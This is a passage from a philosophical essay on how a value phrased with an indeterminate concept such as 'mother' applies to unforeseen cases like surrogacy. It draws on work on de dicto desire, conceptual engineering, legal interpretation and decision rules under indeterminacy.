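| What Edith cared about | The switched boys | The child of Ada (egg), Beth (birth) and Clara (rearing) |
|---|---|---|
| Particular people she knew | each stays in the home where she has always seen him | no verdict, because she never knew them |
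| The property "mother" picked out | each goes to the woman who bore him | Ada if it was the genetic relation, Beth if it was gestation, no determinate verdict if the word picked out neither |
| Whoever "mother" comes to apply to | depends on later speakers | whichever woman later speakers call the mother |
| Whoever does what mothers did | each stays where he is | Clara, if daily care is what counts |

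Edith could have considered the switched boys in 1950, when everyone understood how such a mistake might happen. Wanting them sent back would have been evidence for the property reading. But her answer could not have shown whether she cared about genes or pregnancy, because each boy's genetic mother had also carried him. She might also have felt torn, since a person can have several of these desires at once and not notice until they conflict.

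### Where each reading fails

The "people" reading is the least vulnerable to discoveries, because no medical invention will change which woman Edith used to see with the boy next door. But she said that *children* should stay with their mother, and she would have said the same of children she had never met but had read about in a newspaper. If she cared only about people she knew, her value never extended to Ada, Beth and Clara, so their case cannot unsettle it.

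The property reading presupposes that "mother" picked out one property. If the word only partially referred to the genetic relation and to gestation, then "the property itself" has no determinate referent either, so insisting that Edith cared about the property and not the word doesn't settle what she cared about.

A defender might reply that Edith could have cared about one property even if her word did not pick one out. The flavour of pineapple and hibiscus explains Jules's craving, whatever is written on the menu. Howard assumes, though he admits this is controversial, that someone wants a kind of thing in this way only if the features that explain the desire are the ones that make a thing belong to the kind. By that standard, what Edith cared about depends on what moved her. If she was moved by the sight of girls who had their mothers' eyes, she cared about something genes explain, and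 Ada has the better claim. If she was moved by the way a newborn settles at a voice it heard in the womb, Beth has the better claim.

So Edith's value may have been more determinate than her vocabulary. But the features may have moved her only in combination. Jules has never tasted pineapple without hibiscus, and his craving may not determine what he wants when the kitchen runs out of one of them. He can try each separately and see which he likes, but it may still be unclear whether he has found out what he always craved or acquired a new taste, much as Edwin's verdict on the aeroplane depended on how he first encountered it.

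On the word reading, people could give Edith what she wants by redefining a word. A remark by Williams, whose account of sharpenings supplied the definition of indeterminacy, illustrates this. Someone may want it to be indeterminate whether a man called Harry is bald, or may want the sentence "Harry is bald" to have a certain status in the language. Changing what words mean could achieve the second, but the first would require changing the hair on Harry's head. Similarly, someone who wants Harry to be bald would have to shave his head, but someone who only wants "Harry is bald" to be true could try to persuade people to use "bald" more loosely.

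Suppose a county keeps children in an institution, and Edith complains that they are not with their mothers. If she cared only about how the word "mother" applies, the director could satisfy her without moving any of the children, by persuading everyone to call the matron their mother. Edith would surely feel cheated, which is good evidence that she cared about more than the word.

One could answer the director case by counting only reasoned changes of usage, as Jackman does, but the sons with a warehouse of jadeite could have found respectable reasons too. Or one could say that Edith cared about whoever "mother" applied to *as she used it in 1950*. Later redefinitions then make no difference, but this version, like the property reading, requires the word to have picked out one property in 1950.

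The word reading is correct for some values. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, says that if Americans began driving on the left, she would too, but not because of any intrinsic merit in that side. A person who wants to keep to the correct side of the road wants whichever side the convention makes correct, but it would be odd to want children to live wherever a convention puts them.

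The role reading avoids redefinition, but Edith's description of the role may also have gaps. The mothers in her street carried their children, nursed them, comforted them, taught them to speak and passed on their looks. No one did all of this for the child of Ada, Beth and Clara. If most of it is enough, Clara probably qualifies, but Edith's thoughts in 1950 may not have settled how much is enough, or whether nine months of pregnancy outweigh two years of putting the child to bed. The same problem arises if Edith never spelled out the role and simply wanted children to be with their mothers, as she understood the concept "mother". Her wish then has a gap wherever the concept has one.

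On the role reading, Edith's value would also count in favour of moving a child from a cold and distant mother to a kind aunt, if the aunt would do more of what mothers do. Edith knew such families in 1950, before she heard of any new technology, and she might have rejected this conclusion even then. If she thought the child should still stay with its mother, she cared about more than the role.

### Whether the gap is in the wish or in the wishing

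Even a reader who settles on one of these readings has a further choice about where to locate the indeterminacy. Williams distinguishes two possibilities, which can be stated for Edith as follows:

- *Indeterminate content.* There is one thing Edith determinately wants, that the child be with its mother. If the child is with Ada, it is indeterminate whether this is so.
- *Indeterminate attitude.* Everything a person can want is precise. One candidate is that the child be with the woman who supplied the egg, and another is that it be with the woman who gave birth. It is indeterminate which of these Edith wants.

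Philosophers face a similar choice about degrees of belief. Some represent a person's state of belief by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* explores the alternative that the word "credence" is vague, so it is indeterminate which function counts as the person's credence.

The choice between the two views makes no difference to what Edith should do if their sharpenings match. Suppose she leaves the child with Ada. On the indeterminate-content view, her wish comes true on the genetic sharpening of "mother" but not on the gestational one. On the indeterminate-attitude view, she gets what she wanted on the sharpening of "wants" that assigns her the genetic wish, but not on the one that assigns her the gestational wish. A decision rule that depends only on which acts succeed on which sharpenings will therefore give the same result on both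 views. Williams believes his whole account of choice could be rebuilt on the indeterminate-attitude view, though he calls this a substantive claim and doesn't defend it.

The match could fail, however, because all English speakers contribute to what "mother" means, while facts about Edith alone may bear on which thing she wanted. If she had only ever cared about family likeness, the gestational wish might not be a candidate for what she wanted, even though gestation remains a candidate for what "mother" means. Anyone who locates the indeterminacy in her attitude would then have a reason to favour Ada, but someone who locates it in the content would have that reason only if Edith's private history also narrows the concept she used.

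Where the indeterminacy lies could also affect whether it is reasonable to have the value at all. Andrew Bacon has a theory on which some propositions are themselves vague. According to Spencer's *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague* (2022), Bacon holds that it is never rational to desire a vague proposition, or its negation, for its own sake. On this theory, Edith is making a mistake if she wants, for its own sake, that the child be with its mother, and that proposition is vague. She is not making this mistake if she wants something precise and it is merely unsettled which precise thing she wants.

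Bacon's restriction seems right for some desires. A man who says he doesn't want to be bald probably wants more hair, and he would lose nothing by restating his wish without the vague word. Bacon's *Vagueness and Decision* describes a related idea, natural for people who trace vagueness to language, that an agent's attitudes to precise propositions completely determine what it is rational for the agent to do. Spencer rejects the general restriction. He allows that it may be rational to care about pain for its own sake only if pain is precise, but he argues that one can rationally care about truth even if truth is vague. If Edith thought it good in itself for a child to be with its mother, her desire is more like caring about truth than like not wanting to be bald, because a more precise wish would leave out what she valued.

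### Smith's charge of fetishism

If Edith cares about mothers under a description, one might suspect her of caring about the wrong thing. Michael Smith made a famous charge of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994), though about the desire to do what is right. He was arguing against externalism about moral motivation, which has nothing to do with semantic externalism. It is the view that people can judge an act right without being at all motivated to do it, and without being irrational. Smith's argument goes roughly like this:

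1. When good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. A libertarian whom a friend persuades that it is right to vote for the social democrats will come to want to vote for them.
2. If moral judgements don't motivate by themselves, some separate desire has to explain this.
3. A de re desire can't explain it. Before the argument, the voter wanted to do something he thought right, namely vote libertarian, and he could go on wanting that after he had changed his mind.
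4. A de dicto desire to do whatever is right would explain it.
5. But good people care directly about honesty, justice and the people they love. To care about these things only because it is right to do so is, in Smith's words, "a fetish or moral vice".
6. So externalism gives a false picture of good people.

For the fifth step, Smith borrows a case from Bernard Williams. A man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If he saves his wife both because she is his wife and because morality permits it in such situations, he has had "one thought too many", since she might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

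Carbonell points out that the drowning case is a poor guide to what happens after a change of mind, because the husband doesn't change his mind. She also thinks the extra thought is sometimes welcome. If he could reach his wife only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children, he ought to stop and ask whether that is permissible. And the desire to do right needn't replace his love for her, since he can have both.

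Lillehammer describes cases where the de dicto desire looks admirable or at least forgivable. In one, a woman who is tired of her husband, and for the moment indifferent to his feelings, meets someone charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong, and her standing desire to do right keeps her from it. In another, a father discovers that his son is a murderer who will go to the gas chamber if anyone informs on him. He judges that he should go to the police, and does. Nobody would think better of him if he had directly wanted his son to die.

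Carbonell develops these replies furthest for cases where beliefs change. A devoted watercolour painter might become convinced that morality requires him to give up his art. His love of painting won't vanish overnight, and she thinks it would be suspicious if it did, because a commitment that a person can drop at once was never very deep. His desire to do right can motivate him to stop painting while his other desires are still changing. The desire to do right can also help people who don't yet know what is right. A voter who learns that well-meaning economists disagree about the minimum wage has no direct wish to raise it or leave it as it is, but if she wants to do whatever is right, she will find out more.

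Other replies try to explain the change of motivation without relying solely on a desire to do what is right. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, describes James Dreier's suggestion that good people have a second-order desire, a desire *to desire* what is right. This causes the new social democrat to want social democratic policies for their own sake. Howard proposes that good people want to do what is right in Fodor's sense. They want acts of a certain kind because of the features that make those acts right, as Jules wants burgers for their pineapple and hibiscus. Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest only because cheating would hurt business, lacks this desire, although he wants to do something that is in fact right. Howard does not fully endorse the proposal.

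Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, reports that the de re view of what makes an act praiseworthy has recently supplanted the de dicto view, which goes back to Kant, and that the charge of fetishism is a popular argument for the de re view. Aboodi, in *The wrong time to aim at what's right*, argues that a de dicto motive is less virtuous than another motive for the same right act only when it would be better to act from something like love without deliberating, or when the de dicto motive has practical disadvantages. That seems the fairest conclusion from the cases, since the husband should just jump in, while the father may need the thought of what is right to act at all.

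### From doing right to other values

Outside morality, a de dicto desire often seems reasonable. Bosco imagines Haley, who wants to eat whatever is good for her and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Leafy greens are usually healthy, but many are high in vitamin K, and doctors advise people taking the blood thinner warfarin to avoid such foods. To respond directly to what makes food healthy, Haley would need an underived desire for foods high in vitamin K when she isn't taking warfarin, and similar desires for every other exception. We don't ordinarily expect this of anyone, and a passion for spirulina would seem more like a fetish than Haley's general wish to eat well does.

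Part of the case against wanting rightness de dicto depends on what rightness is. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that calling an act right gives a verdict on how the reasons for and against it balance. If so, someone who cares about the verdict and not the reasons seems to care about a measurement instead of the thing measured. "Mother" and "gold" do not express such verdicts, so the argument doesn't extend to people who want children to be with their mothers or want a ring to be gold. The complaint about the drowning wife extends more easily to these cases. A judge who wanted the switched boys returned to their mothers, but took no interest in the boys, would also be neglecting the people involved.

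A de dicto desire can likewise guide people through ordinary discoveries about mothers and gold. When the hospital admits its mistake, someone who wants each boy to be with his mother comes to believe that a different woman is his mother, and so has a reason to want him to be with her. A widow who wants a gold ring and learns that hers is an alloy has a reason to look for another. Caring about the property itself could guide them in the same way, provided the word picked out a property.

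Neither desire can guide Edith in this way when Ada and Beth both ask for the child. The painter and the libertarian could act on their desires because each had reached a new judgement. Edith has learned that two relations to a child can be split between two women, but not that either woman is the mother. She can't look for more information, as the voter did about the minimum wage, unless she accepts a theory on which there is something left to find out. She might instead rely on a broader desire to do right by the child, and ask what would be best for it, as Justice Kennard would have done in *Johnson v. Calvert*. That desire could move her once she had judged which home was better, but she would have to make that judgement without using her belief that children should stay with their mother.

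## Tests of whether an extended value is still the old one

Edith may not want to set that belief aside. She could extend it to the new case, for instance by counting Beth, who gave birth, as the mother. But she might then wonder whether she was still living by her 1950 value or by a new one with the same wording. Philosophers have argued over a similar question about concepts since P. F. Strawson criticised Rudolf Carnap in 1963.

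### Strawson's objection

Carnap recommended replacing inexact concepts with exact ones that are more useful in science. He called this explication. One of his examples was "fish", which zoologists had replaced with a narrower concept that excludes whales, because more generalisations held for the remaining animals. He thought such a replacement could be more or less satisfactory but not strictly right or wrong, since the old concept was too inexact to provide a standard.

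Strawson objected that this only changes the subject instead of solving a philosophical problem about an everyday concept. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

A zoologist can admit to changing the subject and lose very little, because she wanted good generalisations and now has them. Edith has more to lose, because if her extended concept is about something else, following it may lead her to neglect what she cared about.

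Several replies to Strawson appear in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, edited by Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020). Sally Haslanger's chapter helps to show when the question arises. William III believed that England could avoid war with France, and nobody in his time could have thought about nuclear war. Yet nuclear war clearly counts as war, so we have only subdivided what his concept already covered. If he wanted peace, he wanted something that nuclear war would have ruined. Haslanger adds that new technology may also lead us to redraw distinctions that once seemed exhaustive, as with cyber war. Edith's case is more like cyber war, because "mother" did not already clearly cover either Ada, who supplied the egg, or Beth.

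### Respecting the clear cases

On the most permissive test, an extension preserves a value if it is an admissible sharpening of the old concept, meaning one that respects all the clear cases. The rule that a child's mother is the woman who gave birth to it agrees with every verdict Edith reached in 1950, so she can extend her value to Beth. The rule that favours Ada also passes, so she could extend it to Ada instead.

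The test excludes some extensions. The director who calls the matron of his institution the children's mother fails it, because the matron is clearly not their mother. So does a rule that counts only married women, since everyone in 1950 knew that unmarried women could be mothers. One can also defend the test's leniency on the grounds that if Edith's value did not settle the choice between Ada and Beth, she can't betray it by choosing either.

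But the test may still be too easy to pass. Suppose Edith decides that when one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth, the richer of them is the mother. This rule also agrees with every case she had met. One could exclude it because it conflicts with her conviction that money has nothing to do with who a child's mother is, much as Williams excludes an assignment that counts a patch as red and a redder one as not red. However, Edith was probably just as sure in 1950 that a child inherits its looks from the woman who bore it, and the rule that favours Beth conflicts with that conviction. Edith can't tell from the clear cases alone which of her general convictions an extension must keep.

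The test can also show only that an extended value is compatible with the old one, not that the two are identical. The rules favouring Ada and Beth both pass, so Edith would pass even if she chose between them at random. But the rules can't both be her old value, because they would then be the same value, and they send the child to different homes. For the same reason, when surgeons divide the brain of Parfit's patient between two bodies, the patient can't be both of the people who wake up. Compatibility may be as much continuity as Edith can have if her concept contained a gap, but people usually mean more than that when they say they have kept their values.

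### Doing the old concept's work

A stricter test requires the extended concept to serve the same purpose as the old one. Haslanger suggests that the concept of a family can pass this test when it comes to apply to different households. She imagines a man called Albert, who counts as a family only a husband and wife blessed by a priest and their biological children. If everyone around him shares this concept, they use it to organise who lives together, who looks after the young and the old, and how property passes between generations. If they begin to count adoptive families and same-sex couples with children, the concept applies to more households, but people still use it to organise domestic life. Haslanger therefore regards the change as an improvement to the old concept, not a replacement for it. She doesn't claim that every concept's social role is essential to it.

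Amie Thomasson gives a similar account of "marriage" in her chapter for Burgess and colleagues. Suppose one function of the concept is to mark out close relationships that deserve a special legal status, which in the United States involves about 3,000 obligations and entitlements. The concept serves that function better once it includes same-sex couples. Michael Prinzing likewise argues that a concept persists through a change that preserves its function.

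To apply the test to "mother", suppose Edith extends the word to Clara, who is rearing the child. Whether the extended concept serves the same function as the old one depends on which function Edith considers.

| What people used "mother" to do | Who best fills the role now |
|---|---|
| tell a doctor which diseases a child might inherit | Ada, who supplied the egg |
| identify, at the moment of birth, an adult who is responsible for the baby | Beth, who gave birth |
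| tell a school whom to send for when the child is ill | Clara, who is rearing the child |

In 1950 one woman usually did all three jobs, so nobody had to decide which one was the concept's function. The function therefore seems to be indeterminate in the same way as the word.

Herman Cappelen doubts that concepts have functions. People use words for many purposes on different occasions, and he thinks the only safe general statement about "salmon" is that we use it to talk about salmon. Saying that we use "mother" to talk about mothers would not help Edith. Thomasson answers that dogs use their mouths, and people use forks, for all sorts of things, yet mouths and forks have functions. She mentions two ways to identify a thing's function. On Ruth Millikan's account, it is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why people or nature kept reproducing them. On Robert Cummins's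 account, it is what the thing now contributes to a larger system. Thomasson recommends approaching a word as a programmer approaches unfamiliar software, by working out what it lets people do that they couldn't do as well without it.

This makes the test usable, but neither account gives Edith any say in what the function is. Suppose historians discovered that "mother" had survived mainly because it was useful for settling inheritances. On Millikan's account, that would be its function, but Edith would not conclude that her concern for children had really been about property. Thomasson herself stresses that a concept can serve the people in power and harm everyone else. So a person can lose what she cared about while the concept keeps its function, or stay faithful to her value while refusing to let the concept serve that function.

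Edith could instead consider her own purpose, but that helps only if she valued a child being with its mother for the sake of something else.

Thomasson also separates the function a concept has served from the function it *should* serve, given people's goals. She thinks that what counts as the "same concept" or "same topic" is negotiable too. Someone tracing a word's history and someone trying to solve an old problem with the concept may use different criteria for whether it is still the same. This is a reasonable way to reform a vocabulary, but if Edith and a critic differ over whether she has kept her old value, they can't settle the disagreement by appealing to function until they agree on why they want to know.

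### Keeping the topic or the meaning

Derek Ball, another contributor to the collection by Burgess and colleagues, replies to Strawson by looking at how people argue. Suppose someone who opposes same-sex marriage says that the purpose of marriage is to produce children. If she and her opponent meant different things by "marriage", he could reply that her claim might be true of what she calls marriage but was irrelevant to what he calls marriage. People seldom say that, and are more likely to point out that elderly couples can marry, which makes sense as a reply only if both sides are talking about the same thing. By contrast, if someone simply announces that "leg" will now cover tails, so that horses have five legs, others can respond without examining a horse.

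Suppose Edith extends "mother" to Ada, and a neighbour objects that a mother is someone who has been through labour. If Edith feels she has to answer, perhaps by mentioning women who gave birth by planned caesarean, then by Ball's standard she and the neighbour are still talking about the same subject.

Ball also argues that if everyone in such a debate reaches agreement on reasonable grounds, their agreement can settle what the word meant all along. On this view, the extension changes only what people thought the word applied to. If the participants instead agree that they were talking past each other, that agreement can make it true. If the debate never ends, his account makes no definite prediction. The account is a form of temporal externalism, so it shares the difficulty that Edith's later decision could settle what she had wanted.

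Even without that difficulty, sharing a topic is a weak form of continuity for a value. Edith and her neighbour share a topic in their argument, but one wants the child to live with Ada and the other with Beth. One person can likewise want opposite things on the same topic at different times in her life.

Richard (2020), in *Is Reference Essential to Meaning?*, argues that a word's meaning can persist even if its reference changes. He identifies a word's meaning in a community with what speakers take for granted, and expect each other to take for granted, in using and interpreting it. He compares meanings to species. Just as a species of finch can develop a different beak and still exist, a word's meaning can change without being replaced by another, which is a change *in* meaning but not a change *of* meaning.

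His main argument uses an imaginary history that matches ours until the end of 1929. The Depression is then far worse, fascist regimes spread, and nobody ever thinks of same-sex marriage. The argument runs:

1. In 1919, "marry" meant the same in both histories, because nothing had yet happened to distinguish them.
2. In the imaginary history, it meant the same in 2019 as in 1919, because people went on using it in much the same way.
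3. In our history, it also meant the same in 2019 as in 1919. Speakers dropped the assumption that only a man and a woman can marry, but kept most of the others, such as that married people generally live together.
4. So in 2019 "marry" had the same meaning in both histories.
5. But in our history it referred to a relation that two women can have to each other, and in the imaginary one it did not.
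6. So words can have the same meaning and differ in reference.

The third step is the most doubtful. It relies partly on how little changed compared with what stayed the same, but speakers in 1919 might have thought one of the dropped assumptions mattered more than all the rest. Richard admits that he has no account of how much a meaning can change before a new one replaces it. Ball would presumably reject the first step, because he thinks what a word meant in 1919 can depend on what people later accepted. The two arguments are therefore hard to combine into a single case for continuity.

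Suppose, though, that Richard is right, and that "mother" could have had either of two histories after 1950. In one, speakers extend the word to women like Ada, and in the other to women like Beth. In both, they still assume that mothers are older than their children, usually live with them and worry about them, so by Richard's reasoning the word has probably kept its 1950 meaning. Edith's sentence would then mean the same thing in both histories, but she would want the child to live with a different woman in each. That may be acceptable in a theory of what competent speakers know. But the child can only go to one home, so for someone who wants to preserve a value, Richard's account leaves out the difference that matters most.

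### Near enough to deserve the name

David Lewis allowed that a thing may deserve a name without satisfying everything people believe about its bearer, and in 1989 he applied this to values. He thought there might be nothing that strictly meets every condition people place on a value, but that the name could still go, loosely speaking, to a candidate that deserves it imperfectly. The resulting test is whether the new case comes close enough to what people had in mind, and whether anything else comes as close.

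Suppose engineers build a machine that can carry an embryo from its first days until it is ready to be born. Dora supplies an egg and takes her baby home nine months later. Every mother Edith knew in 1950 had given birth, and Dora has not. But no other woman has any claim to be the child's mother, so Dora seems close enough to those mothers for Edith to reasonably say that the child should stay with Dora. Counting Dora as a mother is a smaller step than choosing between Ada and Beth, even though the technology is stranger, because Ada and Beth each lack something important and neither is clearly closer than the other.

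The test doesn't specify how near is near enough, and Stich, in the dispute about beliefs, found no general rule for this in the history of science. Richard Joyce considers the same difficulty in ethics. Suppose moral language implies that morality has authority over people whatever they want, and nothing in the world has quite that authority. Some natural property might still play much of the role that people gave to moral rightness. A naturalist will say this is near enough and keep the language, while a sceptic will say it is not and conclude there are no moral facts. Joyce builds on Lewis's suggestion and concludes that both positions may be permissible.

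If the same applies to Edith, she could say that Dora is the child's mother, or that such a child has no mother and her value doesn't apply to it. Neither decision would be a mistake about what she used to value, and she couldn't claim that only hers was faithful to it.

Something can also deserve a name without deserving a person's concern. Suppose a man has always wanted to be buried in the churchyard of the village where he was born. A water company floods the valley, and the villagers move uphill, build new houses and keep the old name. The new village may have enough in common with the old one to deserve that name, especially as no other village has a better claim. But if the man wanted to lie near the stream he played in and beside his grandparents' graves, the new churchyard may be worthless to him. What counts as enough for him depends on what he cared about, so the test can't replace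 finding out what that was.

### How judges extend a rule

Judges regularly have to apply rules to cases that the rule-makers didn't foresee, and they have a duty to stay faithful to the rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who brought the phrase "open texture" into the study of law, imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but Hart asked whether it also applies to bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He wrote in 1958 that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning" but will also have a penumbra of debatable cases.

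Hart's examples are much more ordinary than Waismann's. Zeifert (2020), in *Rethinking Hart*, considers this a difference of degree and explains it by their aims. Waismann needed bizarre cases to refute a theory of meaning, while Hart only had to show that judges can't apply rules mechanically, and ordinary cases were enough for that. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that the two men were writing about different phenomena, and partly blames the English translation for leaving out Waismann's reference to concepts. Part of the difference matters for Edith. Someone could have asked the park committee about bicycles on the day it made the rule, and the members might all have given the same answer, in which case their aim would have been clear even though their rule was not.

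Hart thought that a judge has discretion in the penumbra and must choose between competing interests. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he explained that lawmakers' aims are partly indeterminate because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts. The committee wanted peace and quiet in the park, but it had never considered whether to sacrifice some of that for a child with an electric toy car. By deciding the case, the judge makes the committee's aim more determinate. This is close to the view that Edith's value didn't settle the case of Ada and Beth until she extended it.

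Lon Fuller replied that judges need to consider a rule's purpose even in cases that seem to belong to the core. In one of his examples, people want to mount a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright while waiting for a late train, and another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but isn't yet asleep. Anyone who understands the rule's purpose will be more concerned about the second man.

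Fuller's examples also suggest a problem with the test of respecting the clear cases, because a word may clearly cover a case that the aim behind it may not. But a purpose can also fail to decide a case. The Californian statute in *Johnson v. Calvert* was part of a reform meant to remove the legal disadvantages of children born outside marriage. That purpose gave no reason to prefer either the woman who supplied the egg or the woman who gave birth.

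Ronald Dworkin denied that judges have to make new law when no rule settles a case. He often discussed *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The New York statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin held that such principles are already part of the law. He thought judges should look for the interpretation that fits past decisions and shows them in their morally best light, and that this would produce a right answer in nearly every hard case. If he was right, the majority and Justice Kennard in *Johnson v. Calvert* were disagreeing about something the law had already settled.

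Edith could follow Dworkin's advice by examining her other values from 1950. She may have thought that people should keep their promises, which could count against a woman who had agreed to give up the child. She may also have thought that nobody should take a newborn from the woman who had just delivered it. Such convictions are evidence of what she would have accepted, and she should consider them before she concludes that her old outlook had no answer. But they may conflict, and she may never have ranked them. Haslanger accepts that her approach resembles Dworkin's. However, in discussing a related theory in the volume edited by Burgess and colleagues, she doubts that a tradition of using a concept has a single best interpretation.

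Dworkin's method also requires judges to use their present moral views to decide which interpretation is best. This is reasonable for judges, who have to justify using the state's power over the people in court. But if Edith reads her old value in what she now considers its best light, she may find her present opinions in it and believe they were always there. This is more likely the better she thinks of her younger self.

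Edith can still learn from how conscientious judges work. They apply a rule in clear cases even when they dislike it, and they look at its purpose and the surrounding law before deciding that it doesn't settle a case. If they have to add something, they can say so in a written opinion. Edith could keep a similar record of which verdicts her old value required and which she supplied herself. She would then be less likely to mistake a later addition for part of what she originally wanted.

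However, the reasons for a judge's fidelity mostly don't apply to Edith. Legislatures have authority to make rules for other people, and citizens plan their lives around those rules and expect courts to treat similar cases alike. Edith's younger self had no such authority over her, and perhaps nobody has relied on her keeping the value. If she wants to be faithful to it, she needs some other reason. A court's ruling also changes the law, but unless temporal externalists are right, Edith's ruling for Beth doesn't change what she wanted in 1950.

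## Choosing when the goal gives no determinate answer

If Ada and Beth both ask for the child today, Edith has to place the child somewhere, whether or not she has a reason to stay faithful to what she valued in 1950. Her value favours Ada if "mother" is sharpened to mean the genetic mother, and Beth if it is sharpened to mean the gestational mother. Decision theorists have standard advice for people who don't know the facts, but it is less clear what to advise someone who knows all the facts when the facts don't settle which option she should prefer.

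### The Cabinet

Williams approaches the problem through a case about a selfish man named Alpha. Alpha enters the Cabinet, a machine that the philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined, and someone named Omega comes out. The machine disrupts Alpha's mind and body just enough to make it indeterminate whether he is Omega.

Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers him an investment that costs about $100 now and will pay Omega thousands. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. He would invest at once if he were certain that he would be Omega, and would spend the money on a last party if he were certain that he would not.

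A utility function assigns each outcome a number that measures how much the agent values it. Alpha's life up to the Cabinet counts as −100. Further years of life add 100, riches add 100 and a party adds 10.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | −100 |
| Reject | −100 + 100 + 10 = +10 | −100 + 10 = −90 |

Each column is the utility function for a different sharpening of "Alpha is Omega". Alpha desires only that he himself do well, but this desire produces two utility functions because it is indeterminate who he will be. The same method works for other values. One uses a sharpening to decide which of the things the agent cares about are present in each outcome, then adds up what they are worth. More information wouldn't tell Alpha which column to use, because he already knows where every particle will end up.

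### Four rules

Williams compares the Cabinet with a machine that works by chance. It has a 50% chance of leaving its occupant unharmed and a 50% chance of destroying him and building someone else. Faced with that machine, Alpha can multiply each utility by its chance and add the results:

invest: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

reject: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

He should therefore invest. He could do the same sum for the original Cabinet by giving each sharpening a weight of one half, but those halves would no longer be chances of anything. Other rules do without the sum:

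| Rule | How it works | Result for Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | weight the sharpenings equally and choose the act with the highest average | invest (0 against −40) |
| Worst case | choose the act whose lowest utility on any sharpening is highest | reject (−90 against −100) |
| Caprice | an act is permissible if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening | he may do either |
| Randomize | choose at random, with chances equal to the share of sharpenings that favour each act | invest with a chance of 1/2 |

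The name "Caprice" comes from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. The worst-case rule is close to one that Isaac Levi proposed for people whose evidence is too poor to support precise probabilities, such as someone guessing the state of the economy several years from now. In Levi's version, the agent first discards any option that isn't best on at least one of the views she is open to, and then picks the remaining option with the best worst case. Alpha discards nothing at the first stage, so both versions give the same result for him.

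### Four patterns of behaviour

To compare possible dispositions, Williams imagines repeating the experiment many times. The operators might wipe Alpha's memory after each trial, and they might vary how much money Omega stands to gain. Four patterns could emerge:

- **Universal acceptance.** Alpha always invests, whatever the prize.
- **Universal rejection.** Alpha never invests, whatever the prize.
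- **Threshold.** Alpha invests whenever the prize is above a certain size, and never when it is below.
- **Inconstancy.** Alpha sometimes invests and sometimes doesn't, even when the prize stays the same.

Under the worst-case rule, Alpha always rejects, because if he isn't Omega, investing leaves him at −100 and rejecting at −90, whatever the prize for Omega. Under averaging, he should invest when the prize is worth more than 20, since for a prize worth *r*, investing averages (*r* − 100)/2 and rejecting averages −40. Under Randomize, he sometimes invests and sometimes rejects. Caprice allows either choice, so several patterns are possible. For example, he might always invest, or invest only for large prizes.

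Williams favours inconstancy and argues for it by eliminating the other patterns. He doesn't claim that the argument is conclusive. An earlier draft by Williams states its two assumptions most fully. The first is that identity is what matters in survival, so Alpha should take Omega's welfare into account, when acting from self-interest, if and only if he is Omega. The second is that classical logic needs no revision, and every claim is either true or false even when it is indeterminate which. The argument then runs:

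1. Suppose Alpha should always reject. Then he should take no account of Omega's welfare, so by the first assumption he is not Omega. But we supposed that this was indeterminate.
2. Suppose Alpha should always invest. Then by the same reasoning he is Omega, which we also supposed was indeterminate.
3. Suppose he should follow a threshold. The best explanation is that "Alpha is Omega" is true to some degree between 0 and 1, and that his concern for Omega should match that degree. This conflicts with the second assumption.
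4. Only inconstancy is left.

Parfit would reject the first assumption, because he thought Alpha should care about how strongly Omega is connected to him. David Lewis tried to keep the assumption and still agree with Parfit about how to act. According to *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* (Williams 2014), Lewis argued that if identity is indeterminate, caring about it can amount to caring about psychological connection. His argument fits the threshold pattern but requires giving up the second assumption. An epistemicist can also accept a threshold, because on that view Alpha is unsure who Omega is.

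One can make a similar argument about Edith. If a home satisfies her value exactly when the child's mother lives there, a policy of always choosing the woman who gave birth would imply that this woman is the mother. But Williams warns that indeterminacy may call for different responses in different areas, so an argument for inconstancy in one area may not apply to others.

### Choosing at random and tossing a coin

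Alpha can follow Randomize without tossing a coin. Someone choosing between two equally good cupcakes can just take one, without already having a settled disposition to take that one. On Williams's account, choosing at random is a way of choosing, just as choosing quickly is. Tossing a coin is a separate option that the agent may or may not choose.

In the Cabinet case, the difference affects what Alpha may do. Suppose the broker lets him settle the matter with a fair coin, and gives him a bonus worth 1 for doing so. The coin has these expected utilities:

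if Alpha is Omega: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56

if Alpha is not Omega: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94

Investing is better on the first sharpening (100 against 56), and rejecting is better on the second (−90 against −94). Tossing the coin is best on neither, so Alpha may not toss it. Yet if he chooses at random between investing and rejecting, he faces the same chances of the same results as with the coin, but without the bonus. Williams accepts this consequence and finds it "both intriguing and puzzling". He points out that someone who invests at random has taken a side, which can guide later choices, while someone who tosses a coin has tried to stay neutral.

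The rule is also hard to follow exactly. If two-ninths of the sharpenings favour an act, the agent should choose it with probability 2/9, but people can't give a choice an exact probability just by deciding to. A device could, but an agent who lets a device decide is no longer choosing at random in Williams's sense.

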